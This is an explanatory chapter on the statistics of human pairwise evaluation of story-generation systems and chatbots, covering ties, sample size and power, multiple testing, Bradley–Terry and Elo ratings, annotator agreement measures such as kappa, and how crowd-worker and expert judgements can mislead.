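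A draw may not mean that two systems are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied votes from Chatbot Arena, where people put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. They used several rating systems to predict each vote from the earlier ones. When they stopped adjusting the ratings after draws, predictions improved by a relative 0.5% to 3% on average, even though the votes to be predicted still included draws.

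Draws seemed to depend more on the question than on the models. They were 37% more likely on the questions GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective. Pairs of models with similar ratings drew hardly more often than other pairs. Tang and colleagues also found fewer draws on the most subjective questions, perhaps because people react more strongly to creative work. This is a good reason to leave draws out when estimating which model is stronger, but not when describing how often readers would notice the difference.

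### What a majority hides

Suppose X wins every item by two votes to one. The table shows 100% wins for X, although a third of the votes went to Y. This minority may be important for novelty. Readers who have seen many stories about letters to the dead might consistently find continuation B stale, and a table of majorities would not show their disagreement.

Majority voting also makes small preferences look larger. Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of preferring X on any item, independently of the others and with no ties. X gets at least two of the three votes with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, which is 65%. Guan and colleagues' new model won 65% of decided items against Fusion, which could therefore reflect annotators who each preferred it only about 60% of the time. With more annotators per item, the majority figure would rise further even if each annotator's preference stayed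 at 60%. Shares of individual votes are a better basis for comparing studies with different numbers of annotators, if the researchers have published them.

Guan and colleagues had 600 votes for each row and criterion, but these can't go straight into the sign test. Three opinions about the same pair of stories tend to agree, so they contain less information than opinions about three different pairs. Using one verdict per item avoids this problem, but another remains if a few people supply most of the votes, because their habits then affect many items. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) shows this in a study of 100 documents with three judgements per summary. Reducing the total number of annotators from 75 towards 3, while keeping the number of judgements the same, sharply lowered the chance of detecting a real difference.

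### How many items are enough?

The probability that a study detects a difference of a given size is called its power. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%. If a system's true win rate among decided pairs is 0.5 + *δ*, a two-sided test at the 5% level needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4*δ*²) ≈ 1.96 / *δ*²

decided pairs, where 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the advantage quadruples the work. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses the stricter target of 90% power, for which the 1.96 in the final formula becomes 2.63.

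| True win rate | Decided pairs, 80% power | Items in total, if 23% are ties | Decided pairs, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 1,010 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 195 | 250 | 263 |
| 65% | 87 | 113 | 117 |
| 70% | 49 | 64 | 66 |

Some published sample sizes are lower because they are based on a one-sided test. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, report that 617 decided pairs are needed to detect a 55% win rate and 153 to detect a 60% win rate.

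Guan and colleagues' study was large enough to detect an advantage like the one over Fusion, but not a small one. If multi-task learning had given the model a 55% win rate on grammaticality, the study, with 137 decided pairs, would have had only about a 22% chance of detecting it. As Lee points out, failing to find a difference in such a study is not evidence that the systems are equal.

Even so, 200 items was more than usual at the time. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that, among the rating-scale human evaluations it surveyed from a 2019 conference, 69% used 100 items or fewer and 18% used more than 200. A pairwise study with 100 decided items has 80% power only if the true win rate is at least about 64%. Gurung and Lapata had 20 items for each pair of story systems. With 20 items, a system needs 15 wins to pass a two-sided test. It has an 80% chance of reaching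 15 only if its true win rate is at least about 80%.

Many differences between systems are smaller than that. Lee examined pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decided votes each. In the median pair the better model won 82% of those votes, but in the closest tenth of pairs it won 58% or less. Detecting a difference that small with 90% power takes about 395 votes or more. Lee suspects that this sample makes the method look better than it is, because pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes. Choosing how to divide the votes among types of prompt helps little if the better model's advantage is small on every type.

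Lee recommends first collecting 30 to 100 decided judgements to estimate *δ*, then using that estimate to plan the full study. In one example, a system wins 56% of 50 pilot judgements, which implies a full study of 731 judgements. But the standard error of a percentage from 50 judgements is about 7 points, so the true rate could easily be 50%, which would require an infinite number of judgements, or 65%, which would require about 117. A pilot is useful for estimating the share of ties, but it is safer to set *δ* to the smallest advantage that would matter.

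### Testing many things at once

Guan and colleagues ran 16 tests, eight comparisons on each of two criteria. If the systems had all been equally good and the tests independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would have been 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. When a study compares a new system with several baselines on five criteria, a reported win on creativity may therefore be due to chance.

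The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 16 tests, a result needs a *p*-value below 0.05/16, or about 0.003. Guan and colleagues don't mention a correction, but 14 of their 16 results pass this one, if the printed wins and losses are right. The two exceptions are the grammaticality comparisons against the version without multi-task learning (a result they didn't call significant) and against the GPT-2 trained further on the stories.

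That second result, against the GPT-2 trained further on the stories, passes a less strict correction called Holm's method. This method tests the smallest *p*-value against 0.05/16, the next against 0.05/15 and so on, stopping at the first failure. The second result's *p*-value is the 15th smallest, so it has to be below 0.05/2, or 0.025, and it is. There is reasonable evidence for this advantage too, although it is weaker than the two asterisks indicate.

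No correction for the number of tests deals with a fault that affects them all. The same 200 stories by Guan and colleagues' model appear in every row, so if the model happened to write unusually well on those openings, all eight comparisons benefit. Corrections also can't account for tests that researchers ran but didn't report. The best protection is to name one main criterion and one main comparison in advance, but *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a survey in which only 13% of papers on text generation explicitly stated their hypotheses, and 23% reported any statistical analysis. (Multiple testing also comes up in the dispute over min-p, a sampling method discussed later.)

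### Putting systems on one scale

A table with every pair of ten systems has 45 rows. The Bradley–Terry model summarises them by giving each system a strength *s*. The probability that system 1 beats system 2 is

P(1 beats 2) = exp(*s*₁) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(*s*₂ − *s*₁))

Only differences between strengths matter, so one system's strength can be fixed at zero.

With two systems, the difference in strength can be calculated directly from the wins and losses. If Guan and colleagues' model beats Fusion with probability *p*, the probability of 100 wins and 54 losses is proportional to *p*¹⁰⁰(1 − *p*)⁵⁴, which is greatest when *p* = 100/154. By the formula, exp(*s*₁ − *s*₂) is then 100/54, so the difference in strength is the natural logarithm of 100/54, or 0.62. If Fusion's strength is set to 0, the strength of Guan and colleagues' model is 0.62. These strengths give the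 same information as the 65% win rate, but on a scale where other systems can also be placed.

The same calculation puts the new model 0.41 above the GPT-2 trained further on the stories, which it beat by 84 to 56. That puts this GPT-2 0.21 above Fusion, so under Bradley–Terry it would be expected to beat Fusion 55% of the time. Guan and colleagues never compared the two. The prediction combines the errors of both comparisons, and a rough 95% interval runs from 43% to 66%, so we can't tell from these results which is better.

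When there are more comparisons, a computer adjusts all the strengths until each system's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Huot and colleagues used this method to turn their annotators' choices into a single ranking of story systems and human writers for each criterion. The method fails for a system that wins every comparison, because a greater strength always fits the data better, so the estimate grows without limit. Gurung and Lapata's human-written chapters would have come close to causing this failure, since they won almost every time in preliminary tests.

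Many leaderboards report these strengths on the Elo scale from chess. Multiplying a difference in Bradley–Terry strength by about 174 converts it to Elo points, so the new model's lead of 0.62 over Fusion becomes 107 points. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. Counting each tie as half a win reduces the lead over Fusion from 107 points to 81.

True Elo ratings are calculated differently, one comparison at a time. If system A has rating *R*, expected score *E* and actual score *S* (1 for a win, ½ for a tie, 0 for a loss), its new rating is *R* + *K*(*S* − *E*), where *K* controls how much each comparison can change the rating. The expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)), where *d* is the opponent's rating minus A's.

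Suppose A and B both start at 1,000 and *K* is 32. If A wins, it rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. If B wins the next comparison, A falls to 998.5, losing slightly more than it gained because it was now the favourite. If B had won first and A second, A would have ended at 1,001.5, even though each would still have one win. Giving later results more weight makes sense for chess players, whose recent games are the best guide to their current form, but a fixed language model's ability does not change. Chatbot Arena replaced Elo with Bradley–Terry, which gives more stable results. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, Elo also predicted votes less accurately than the other three rating systems, by a median of 3.6 percentage points.

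### When preferences go in circles

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that systems can be placed on a single scale, so if X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, then X must usually beat Z. This property is called transitivity. Majority votes can violate it even when each annotator's own judgements are transitive.

Suppose three annotators rank three continuations of Ruth's story: the trip to the post office (A), the letters to the lake (B) and "By December she could walk it" (C). One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Bradley–Terry gives all three continuations the same strength and predicts an even split for every pair, although each majority got 67% of the votes. The strengths alone wouldn't show this mismatch, but a researcher can check for it by comparing the predicted win rates with the actual ones.

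Most recent work on such cycles concerns judge models. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked two older OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, to compare answers to a set of varied instructions. For each of four sets of three systems, they counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences formed a cycle. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three systems were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them on 21% to 23%, only slightly below the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each pair.

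One cause was the order of presentation. On more than 96% of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's preference changed with the order in at least one of the three comparisons. But GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even on instructions where reversing the order made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that it weighed different qualities in different pairs, as a reader might by judging B on its idea in one comparison and on its ferry in the next. Letting the judge declare ties made cycles more common. *ELSPR* (2025) proposes removing such contradictions from the data used to train judge models, after changes to the prompt had helped only a little.

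Averaging over many instructions removed nearly all of the problem. Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the overall win rates of 20 systems when GPT-4-Turbo judged every pair in both orders. The rates still didn't fit a single scale exactly. As contestants, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, so on a single scale they would have done equally well against Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo 72%. Both judge models date from 2023, so these results don't show how often current models or people produce cycles.

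### Comparing everything with one baseline

To save money, researchers often compare every system with the same baseline and rank the systems by their win rates against it. Twenty systems then need 19 comparisons instead of 190. Small departures from transitivity matter more in this design, because the ranking depends on how each system fares against one opponent. When Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 systems as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the systems kept the same position in every ranking. On average, two rankings agreed on 61% of positions.

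They recommend comparing every pair of systems and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. With a correction for length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes slightly, from 0.95 to 0.964. They also tested a tournament that needs fewer comparisons because it matches a new system with opponents of similar strength. Adding a system to a leaderboard of 20 takes about five opponents, and the rankings were nearly as good as those from comparing every pair.

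A baseline can mislead even if preferences are transitive. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested 22 models as baselines on 750 prompts, 250 of them for creative writing, with judge models choosing the winners. The strongest baseline, OpenAI's o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts give almost no information about which of its opponents is better. A very weak baseline has the same problem, because nearly every model beats it.

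A prompt is informative for two systems if they get different results against the baseline. With o3 as the baseline, an average of 45% of prompts were informative, compared with 61% for the best baseline, o3 Mini. Detecting a 55% win rate in a one-sided test takes 617 informative prompts. At 45%, that requires 1,372 prompts in total, far more than the 750 available. As a result, rankings made with o3 agreed less with the all-pairs ranking. With one of the judges, the correlation was 0.82 for o3 and 0.96 for Gemma 3 27B, a model from the middle of the field.

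The best baseline for ranking is therefore a system of middling quality, and the standard for middling changes as the systems improve. With only three systems, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs, which takes no more judgements than comparing each system with an outside baseline.

They make an exception for studies with a natural baseline, such as a new method being compared with existing ones. Guan and colleagues' table is of this type, with their own model in every row. It is well suited to showing that their model beat each rival, but it is a poor basis for ranking the rivals. Determining whether DSRL was better than Fusion, for example, requires a direct comparison.

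## How far do annotators agree with one another?

In most pairwise studies of stories, annotators choose the same winner only somewhat more often than they would by chance. They may be careless, understand the question differently or prefer different stories. The usual measure of agreement can also be misleadingly low when one system wins nearly every comparison.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the probability that two annotators, picked at random, gave the same answer about the same item. In the five invented items from the previous section, three annotators compared systems X and Y for novelty, which gives three pairs of annotators per item. On item 1 everyone chose X, so all three pairs agree. On item 2 the votes were X, X and Y, so one pair in three agrees. Items 4 and 5 also have one agreeing pair each, and item 3 has none. Raw agreement is the average across the items, (1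 + ⅓ + 0 + ⅓ + ⅓) / 5 = 0.40.

In general, if *n* annotators judge each item and *n*ᵢⱼ of them give item *i* the answer *j*, the agreement on that item is

*P*ᵢ = Σⱼ *n*ᵢⱼ(*n*ᵢⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

and raw agreement, *P*, is the average over all items.

Some of this agreement would happen by luck. X received 7 of the 15 votes, while Y and ties received 4 each. Two people who drew their answers at random in those proportions would agree with probability (7/15)² + (4/15)² + (4/15)², or 0.36. Fleiss' kappa subtracts this chance agreement, *P*ₑ, and divides by the most that annotators could have gained over it:

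κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ) = (0.40 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.06

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance. The same scale applies to the kappas beside each row of Guan and colleagues' table.

Many papers attach a label to kappa, usually from a 1977 scale that calls 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, notes that not all researchers accept these thresholds. Kappa is easier to picture as a percentage. Suppose there are two possible answers, each receives half the votes overall, and every annotator has the same probability *p* of choosing the more popular text in a pair. Kappa is then (2*p* − 1)², so a kappa of 0.2 means that annotators choose the more popular text 72% of the time, and 0.4 means 82%.

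### When nearly every vote goes the same way

Kappa can be below zero even when annotators almost always choose the same system. Suppose that system X is clearly better, and three annotators judge ten items without ties. All three choose X on eight items, and two of the three choose it on the other two. Raw agreement is 0.87, but X has 28 of the 30 votes (93%), so chance agreement is 0.88 and kappa is −0.07.

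Two annotators can agree on almost every item and still have a kappa of 0. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that remember their users' preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but a two-annotator version of kappa was exactly 0. On another question in the same study, they agreed on 99.25% of 400 situations and kappa was 0.985.

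Kappa drops sharply when nearly all votes are the same, because annotators can then exceed chance agreement only by agreeing on the exceptions. In the ten invented items, the two votes for Y fell on different items, so no two annotators agreed on where Y was better. The low kappa correctly reflects this, but it does not mean that a fourth annotator would be likely to disagree about X.

In pairwise studies, kappa also depends on how researchers label the answers. Suppose X appeared on the left for five of the ten items, including one of the two with a split vote. If researchers record "left" and "right" instead of "X" and "Y", each label gets 15 of the 30 votes. Chance agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises from −0.07 to 0.73, even though the annotators' votes are the same. A published kappa is hard to interpret without knowing which labels the researchers used.

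Free-marginal kappa avoids this problem by ignoring how often annotators used each answer. With *k* possible answers, it sets chance agreement at 1/*k*:

κ_free = (*P* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

Free-marginal kappa is 0.73 for the ten items under either labelling. With two annotators, it is the same as an older coefficient called S. It assumes that all answers are equally likely, which James considers a limitation. For example, if three inattentive annotators answer "yes" to everything, free-marginal kappa is 1. Neither version of kappa is enough alone, so a study should also report raw agreement and the share of votes for each answer.

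### Agreement in studies of stories

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *DOC*, tested a system that expands a brief outline into a detailed one before it writes the story. Three annotators compared each pair of passages, of 1,000 to 1,500 words each, and could also answer that both were good or neither was. These are the Fleiss' kappas:

| *DOC* compared with | Coherence | Relevance | Interest |
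|---|---|---|---|
| Re3, an earlier story system | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| OPT-175B with a brief outline | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3 with a brief outline | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

These values are low, but Yang and colleagues point out that most kappas in the Re3 study were below 0.1, and some were below zero. They credit the improvement to a better annotation company and a more focused task, since the Re3 annotators had judged whole stories. Even so, they told annotators to skim. At $1.20 per comparison and a target of about $20 an hour, annotators had about three and a half minutes for text that takes eight to twelve minutes to read at an ordinary speed.

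People who often disagree about individual pairs can still prefer the same system overall. Annotators judged 60% of the new system's passages interesting and 39% of Re3's, a statistically significant difference, even though kappa for that question was only 0.15.

A later study shows how much the choice of measure matters. Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives*, had language models assemble stories mostly from paragraphs copied out of human books. They call the results Frankentexts. Three annotators answered yes-or-no questions about 30 of these stories, one story at a time. Raw agreement and free-marginal kappa in this table follow from the published figures:

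| Question | Share of the commoner answer | Votes matching the majority | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Free-marginal kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it relevant to the prompt? | 91% | 92% | 84% | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Is it coherent? | 71% | 83% | 67% | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Did a human or an AI write it? | 61% | 74% | 49% | −0.08 | −0.02 |

The "votes matching the majority" column in Pham and colleagues' paper probably gives the share of individual votes that matched the majority, since the figures reproduce all three kappas when read that way. The paper describes the column as how often two of the three annotators agreed, which can't be right because at least two of three people always agree when there are only two possible answers.

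They attribute the low kappas to skewed votes. This is a good explanation for relevance, where only 8 of the 90 votes were "no" and those fell on seven different stories. Annotators agreed that most stories were relevant but not on which ones were the exceptions. Skew doesn't explain the low kappa for authorship, because annotators really could not agree about who wrote the stories. They matched the majority vote 74% of the time, and three people tossing coins would match their own majority 75% of the time.

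In a separate test, three annotators used seven-point scales to compare 20 Frankentexts with 20 stories that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in the ordinary way. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81 for language, 0.75 for plot, 0.73 for overall interest, 0.58 for development and 0.52 for creativity. These values are much higher than the kappas in *DOC*, but the two measures aren't directly comparable, since alpha can count neighbouring points on a scale as partial agreement. The Frankentexts also consisted mostly of paragraphs from human books, so they were easy to tell apart from the model's own prose, which made agreement easier.

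### Does novelty divide annotators more than consistency?

Some results suggest that people agree less about novelty than about other qualities, perhaps because novelty depends on what each of them has already read. Creativity had the lowest alpha in Pham and colleagues' pairwise test. In *The Next Chapter* (2023), where people rated older systems' stories one at a time, they agreed more about coherence, logic and relatedness than about interest.

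Before their main study, Gurung and Lapata had three annotators compare 20 pairs of chapters, one by the untrained model and one by the same model after it had written a plan. Kappa was highest for creativity (0.22), followed by development (0.19), plot (0.18), characters (0.10) and language (0.06). In the Frankentext comparison, by contrast, agreement was highest for language. In *DOC*, annotators agreed less about interest than about the other two criteria when they compared the system with two of its rivals, but more when they compared it with the third.

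These differences are small given how little data there is. If annotators had answered at random, a kappa from 20 pairs would typically land about 0.1 above or below zero, so the order of Gurung and Lapata's criteria could easily be due to chance. Skew also makes the criteria harder to compare, because kappa can be low when one system wins nearly every time, even if annotators' tastes don't differ. These questions were about creativity or interest, not novelty alone. Pham and colleagues asked whether single stories were novel, but they left that question out of their table of agreement.

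The evidence is therefore mixed on whether annotators disagree more about novelty than about consistency. There is slightly more evidence that relevance is easier to agree on. In *DOC*, annotators agreed more about relevance than about coherence in all three comparisons, perhaps because they could check the passage against a specific event from the outline.

### Carelessness, an unclear question or taste

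Suppose two annotators disagree about which continuation of Ruth's story is more novel. The one who chose the trip to the post office may have clicked without reading, taken "novel" to mean "like something from a novel", or read a dozen stories about letters to the dead and grown tired of them. These explanations call for different remedies, even though they all lead to the same vote.

Researchers can help identify careless annotators by showing them a pair they have already judged, after a delay and with the order reversed. An annotator who was guessing will often switch, whereas one with a settled taste should choose the same text again. But a conscientious annotator may also switch if the two texts are equally good.

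*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used this method for ratings of how similar two responses were. On its three five-point scales, annotators' ratings moved by an average of 0.33, 0.25 and 0.21 points, and never by more than one point. The study also included pairs of identical responses to catch inattentive annotators, and in one round these pairs received the top mark in 15 of 16 judgements. Preferences between stories may be less stable, since Belz and Kow's annotators were far from perfectly consistent with themselves even about the clarity of short factual texts.

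Asking annotators the same question twice can't show whether they disagree because of taste or because the question is unclear, since someone who misreads it will probably misread it the same way both times. Looking at their reasons is more useful. *The Next Chapter* inspected its fluency ratings and found that some annotators were much stricter about grammar than others. Specifying whether grammar counts towards fluency should reduce that disagreement without affecting differences of taste. The improvement in *DOC* is harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues changed the annotators and the task at the same time.

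*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read while they compared AI responses. Annotators who agreed with each other re-read more often, while those who disagreed more often went back and forth between the two responses at least twice, which the paper interprets as indecision. This suggests that some disagreement comes from pairs that are nearly equal, where neither closer reading nor a better question would produce a clear winner.

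### What 25 opinions show

With three annotators, a two-to-one vote could reflect almost any division of opinion among readers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected far more votes per item in *Artificial Hivemind*. They chose ten pairs of responses to each of 50 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, such as for a metaphor about time. Twenty-five people judged each pair, which gave 12,500 preferences. The annotators reported which response they preferred overall and how strongly, so the data do not isolate novelty. Most of the requests were also not for stories.

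Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement using Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of votes for each answer. Entropy is zero if everyone gives the same answer and highest if the answers are equally common. Most pairs had entropy towards the high end of this range, and votes for some were split almost evenly across all the options. The researchers attribute this disagreement to individual preferences among responses of similar quality.

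High entropy can exaggerate the conflict, however. If strong and slight preferences count as different answers, 13 people who strongly prefer a response and 12 who slightly prefer it look divided, even though all 25 chose the same one. For another part of their analysis, the researchers used a simpler measure:

disagreement = 1 − (votes for the more popular response + half the ties) / all votes

This measure ignores the strength of preferences, but it wrongly treats a unanimous tie as maximum disagreement. If all 25 people judge two responses equally good, it equals 0.5, its highest possible value, the same as when half of them prefer each response.

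If 25 annotators each tossed a coin, they would split 15 to 10 or wider 42% of the time. A split must reach 18 to 7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The vote counts alone therefore can't show whether an even split comes from two groups with firm opinions or from 25 people who don't care. Asking the same people to judge the pair again would help, as would checking whether they vote together on other items. If the readers who reject the letters to the lake also reject the strange idea in most other pairs, they probably share a taste.

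(The paper's best-known claim, that different models give strikingly similar answers, is in dispute. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) challenges three of its results on that subject.)

### Is disagreement noise or information?

One view is that disagreement is noise, which researchers can remove by collecting more votes. As the previous section showed, a majority picks the more popular text more often than a single annotator does. At a kappa of 0.2, a single annotator picks it 72% of the time, while a majority of nine picks it 93% of the time if they judge independently. A low kappa means that single annotators are unreliable, but their combined verdict can be much more reliable. James notes that measures for single annotators often underestimate how stable combined verdicts are.

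Adding annotators makes a majority vote more accurate only if each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose 30% of annotators notice that Ruth rides home on a ferry that no longer runs, and the rest skim the text and vote for that continuation as the more consistent one. A majority vote among three annotators would be right 22% of the time, and among nine only 10% of the time. In this case, one careful reader who can point to the sentence that contradicts the ferry ride is better evidence than the vote.

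The other view is that disagreement contains useful information, which a majority vote discards. Readers with settled minority tastes haven't made a mistake, and collecting more votes only makes it more likely that they are outvoted. Jiang and colleagues argue that current methods for training and judging models assume a single consensus about quality and so fail to reward responses that appeal to different people. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether a model can stand in for annotators, found a similar effect in a simulation with two groups of annotators. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger one dominated the pool.

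Averaging annotators' votes makes more sense for consistency than for novelty, provided that the annotators read carefully. Leaving aside deliberate contradictions, a text either contradicts itself or doesn't, but two readers can disagree about novelty and both be right about what is new to them. If researchers publish every vote with an anonymous annotator label, others can calculate the majority and also see which annotators were outvoted and whether they were usually the same ones.

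## What makes a human verdict misleading?

Annotators can agree and still be wrong. For example, if a researcher loads the wrong system's stories into the survey, the annotators may agree perfectly on a false result. Errors that agreement doesn't reveal can come from the choice of annotators, the question they are asked, how they read the texts, or the analysis.

### Crowd workers and English teachers

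*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) surveyed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that used crowd workers to judge stories, puns, metaphors and similar texts. Of these, 35 didn't report what the workers earned, 32 didn't report what qualifications they needed, and 14 didn't report how many people judged each item. All the texts were in English, but only 11 papers mentioned a language test or a restriction to English-speaking countries.

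The researchers then ran the most common design themselves. They took 200 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with a human story cut to at most 150 words, and generated competing stories with a version of GPT-2 trained on the same forum. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each story from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The workers lived in English-speaking countries and had good records on the platform.

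Separate groups of workers rated the human stories on three different days, and another group rated GPT-2's stories. Another group saw both stories for each prompt together. Three English teachers rated all the human stories and, a week later, all of GPT-2's, without knowing that a machine had written them. The table shows the average ratings, with those for human stories first.

| Criterion | Workers, separately (range over three days for human stories) | Workers, side by side | Teachers, separately |
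|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.86–4.00 v. 3.94 | 3.83 v. 3.82 | 4.50 v. 4.56 |
| Coherence | 3.92–4.11 v. 3.82 | 3.83 v. 3.39 | 4.38 v. 3.73 |
| Relevance | 3.46–3.71 v. 3.44 | 3.49 v. 2.70 | 3.82 v. 2.54 |
| Likability | 3.37–3.73 v. 3.42 | 3.48 v. 2.99 | 3.69 v. 2.96 |

When workers saw the stories separately, the human stories scored slightly lower than GPT-2's on the first day and higher on the second. When workers saw them side by side, the human stories scored clearly higher on everything except grammar, which GPT-2 handled well. The gap opened mainly because workers rated GPT-2 lower, with its relevance score falling from 3.44 to 2.70. Workers notice more easily that a story wanders from its prompt when they can compare it with one that doesn't.

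The teachers found the difference between human and GPT-2 stories without seeing them side by side, and Karpinska and colleagues recommend expert annotators where possible. But the teachers had read 200 human stories before they saw any of GPT-2's, while each group of crowd workers who rated stories separately saw only one kind. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, and most workers rated only one or two. Some of the teachers' advantage may therefore come from practice and from having seen both kinds of story, and researchers could give crowd workers the same experience.

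The paper's discussion overstates one difference between the teachers and the workers. It compares the teachers' ratings of GPT-2 with figures that, according to the paper's table, are the workers' ratings of human stories. The correct figures show that the teachers rated GPT-2's coherence only 0.09 lower than the workers did, not 0.38. On coherence, the teachers differed from the workers mainly by rating human stories higher.

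Agreement was a poor guide to which group to trust. On the human stories, Krippendorff's alpha for coherence was 0.14 among the teachers and 0.14 among the first day's workers. For relevance it was 0.25 and 0.27. (All three teachers did give identical marks more often, on 25% of the stories for coherence, compared with 16.5% for the workers.)

Reading time was more informative. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers whose median time per story was under 40 seconds. The teachers averaged 70 seconds on human stories and 87 on GPT-2's. Mechanical Turk's timer hid these short reading times because it kept running on tasks that workers had accepted but not started. It recorded an average of 360 seconds per story for one worker whose true average was 22. Removing the fast workers from the second day's data raised the coherence rating of the human stories from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the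 teachers' 4.38.

The teachers cost only a little more than the workers, at $187.50 per 200 stories compared with $144. They could also explain their ratings. Two of them met to discuss 60 ratings they had strongly disagreed on, and reached agreement on 80%. In about a fifth of the 60, one teacher rejected their own earlier rating as a lapse. Other disputes came from slang, which one teacher marked as bad grammar and the other accepted as right for the story.

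How carefully annotators read may matter more than whether they are balanced by age, sex or nationality. Prolific, which supplies annotators, reports that demographics explain about 1% of how people judge, based on more than 100,000 comparisons. The same project found that annotators rewarded substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, but that a model trained on their pooled preferences would still learn to flatter.

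### When an average reverses a preference

Averaging ratings can also produce the wrong winner, even when annotators are careful and honest. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) analysed this common practice using the economic theory of lotteries. They treated each system as a lottery whose prizes are texts, and its average rating as an estimate of how much a reader values a ticket. That estimate is valid only under conditions that studies of stories often don't meet.

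Rounding can make a human verdict misleading. Suppose an annotator privately values texts from 0 to 5 and rounds up to give a mark from 1 to 5. System X writes only texts worth 3.0, so it always gets a 3. Half of system Y's texts are worth 2.1 and half are worth 3.1, so they get marks of 3 and 4. Y wins the study with an average mark of 3.5, although the annotator values its texts at only 2.6 on average.

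In general, let *u* be a text's true value and *r* the amount that rounding adds to it. If X is truly better, the ratings reverse the preference when

average *r* of Y − average *r* of X > average *u* of X − average *u* of Y

In the example, 0.9 is greater than 0.4. Since *r* is always less than 1, a reversal can happen only between systems whose true averages are less than a point apart, as those of new systems and their predecessors often are. But if each system's texts vary widely in value, the rounding errors will be similar for both and mostly cancel.

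Annotators' marks also aren't in the same units. If two annotators prefer X by one point and a third prefers Y by four, Y has the higher average. Averages are safe if everyone agrees on the best and worst possible texts and gives those the same marks. Researchers can approximate this in translation by showing annotators a perfect translation and a terrible one, but they can't show them the best possible continuation of Ruth's story.

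Pairwise choices avoid both of these problems but share a third, because a win rate counts every loss the same, however bad it is. Suppose a system writes the better story nine times out of ten and a string of racial slurs the tenth time. It has a 90% win rate, but no publisher would use it. Only the reader can decide whether one such failure outweighs nine good stories.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore propose leaving that decision to the annotator. In their method, system-level probabilistic assessment (SPA), each annotator reads several texts from each of two systems, X and Y, and then estimates, from 0 to 100, the chance that X is a better writer than Y. The researchers average these estimates and test whether the result differs from 50%. As an optional check, they also ask for the chance that Y is better, and drop anyone whose two answers add up to more than 110%.

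The researchers tested the method on human stories and on stories by four sizes of GPT-3, which from smallest to largest are Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. Ninety crowd workers each read stories for five prompts, rated them from 1 to 5 and gave SPA estimates. The researchers expected each model's stories to beat those of the next smaller model. They also expected human stories to beat Ada's and to tie with Davinci's, because an earlier study had found that readers couldn't tell human and Davinci stories apart.

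| Comparison | Expected result | SPA: average chance that the first is better | First system's lead in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada v. human | Human better | 42.0% (*p* < 0.10) | −0.82 (*p* < 0.01) |
| Babbage v. Ada | Babbage better | 68.8% (*p* < 0.01) | 0.64 (*p* < 0.01) |
| Curie v. Babbage | Curie better | 63.0% (*p* < 0.01) | 0.32 (not significant) |
| Davinci v. Curie | Davinci better | 57.5% (*p* < 0.01) | 0.24 (not significant) |
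| Human v. Davinci | Level | 54.4% (not significant) | −0.39 (*p* < 0.10) |

SPA reportedly recovered all five expected results and the ratings only two, but these counts depend on a lenient significance threshold of 10%. At the usual 5%, SPA no longer separates Ada from the human writers, so it recovers four. The ratings no longer put Davinci ahead of the human writers, so they recover three.

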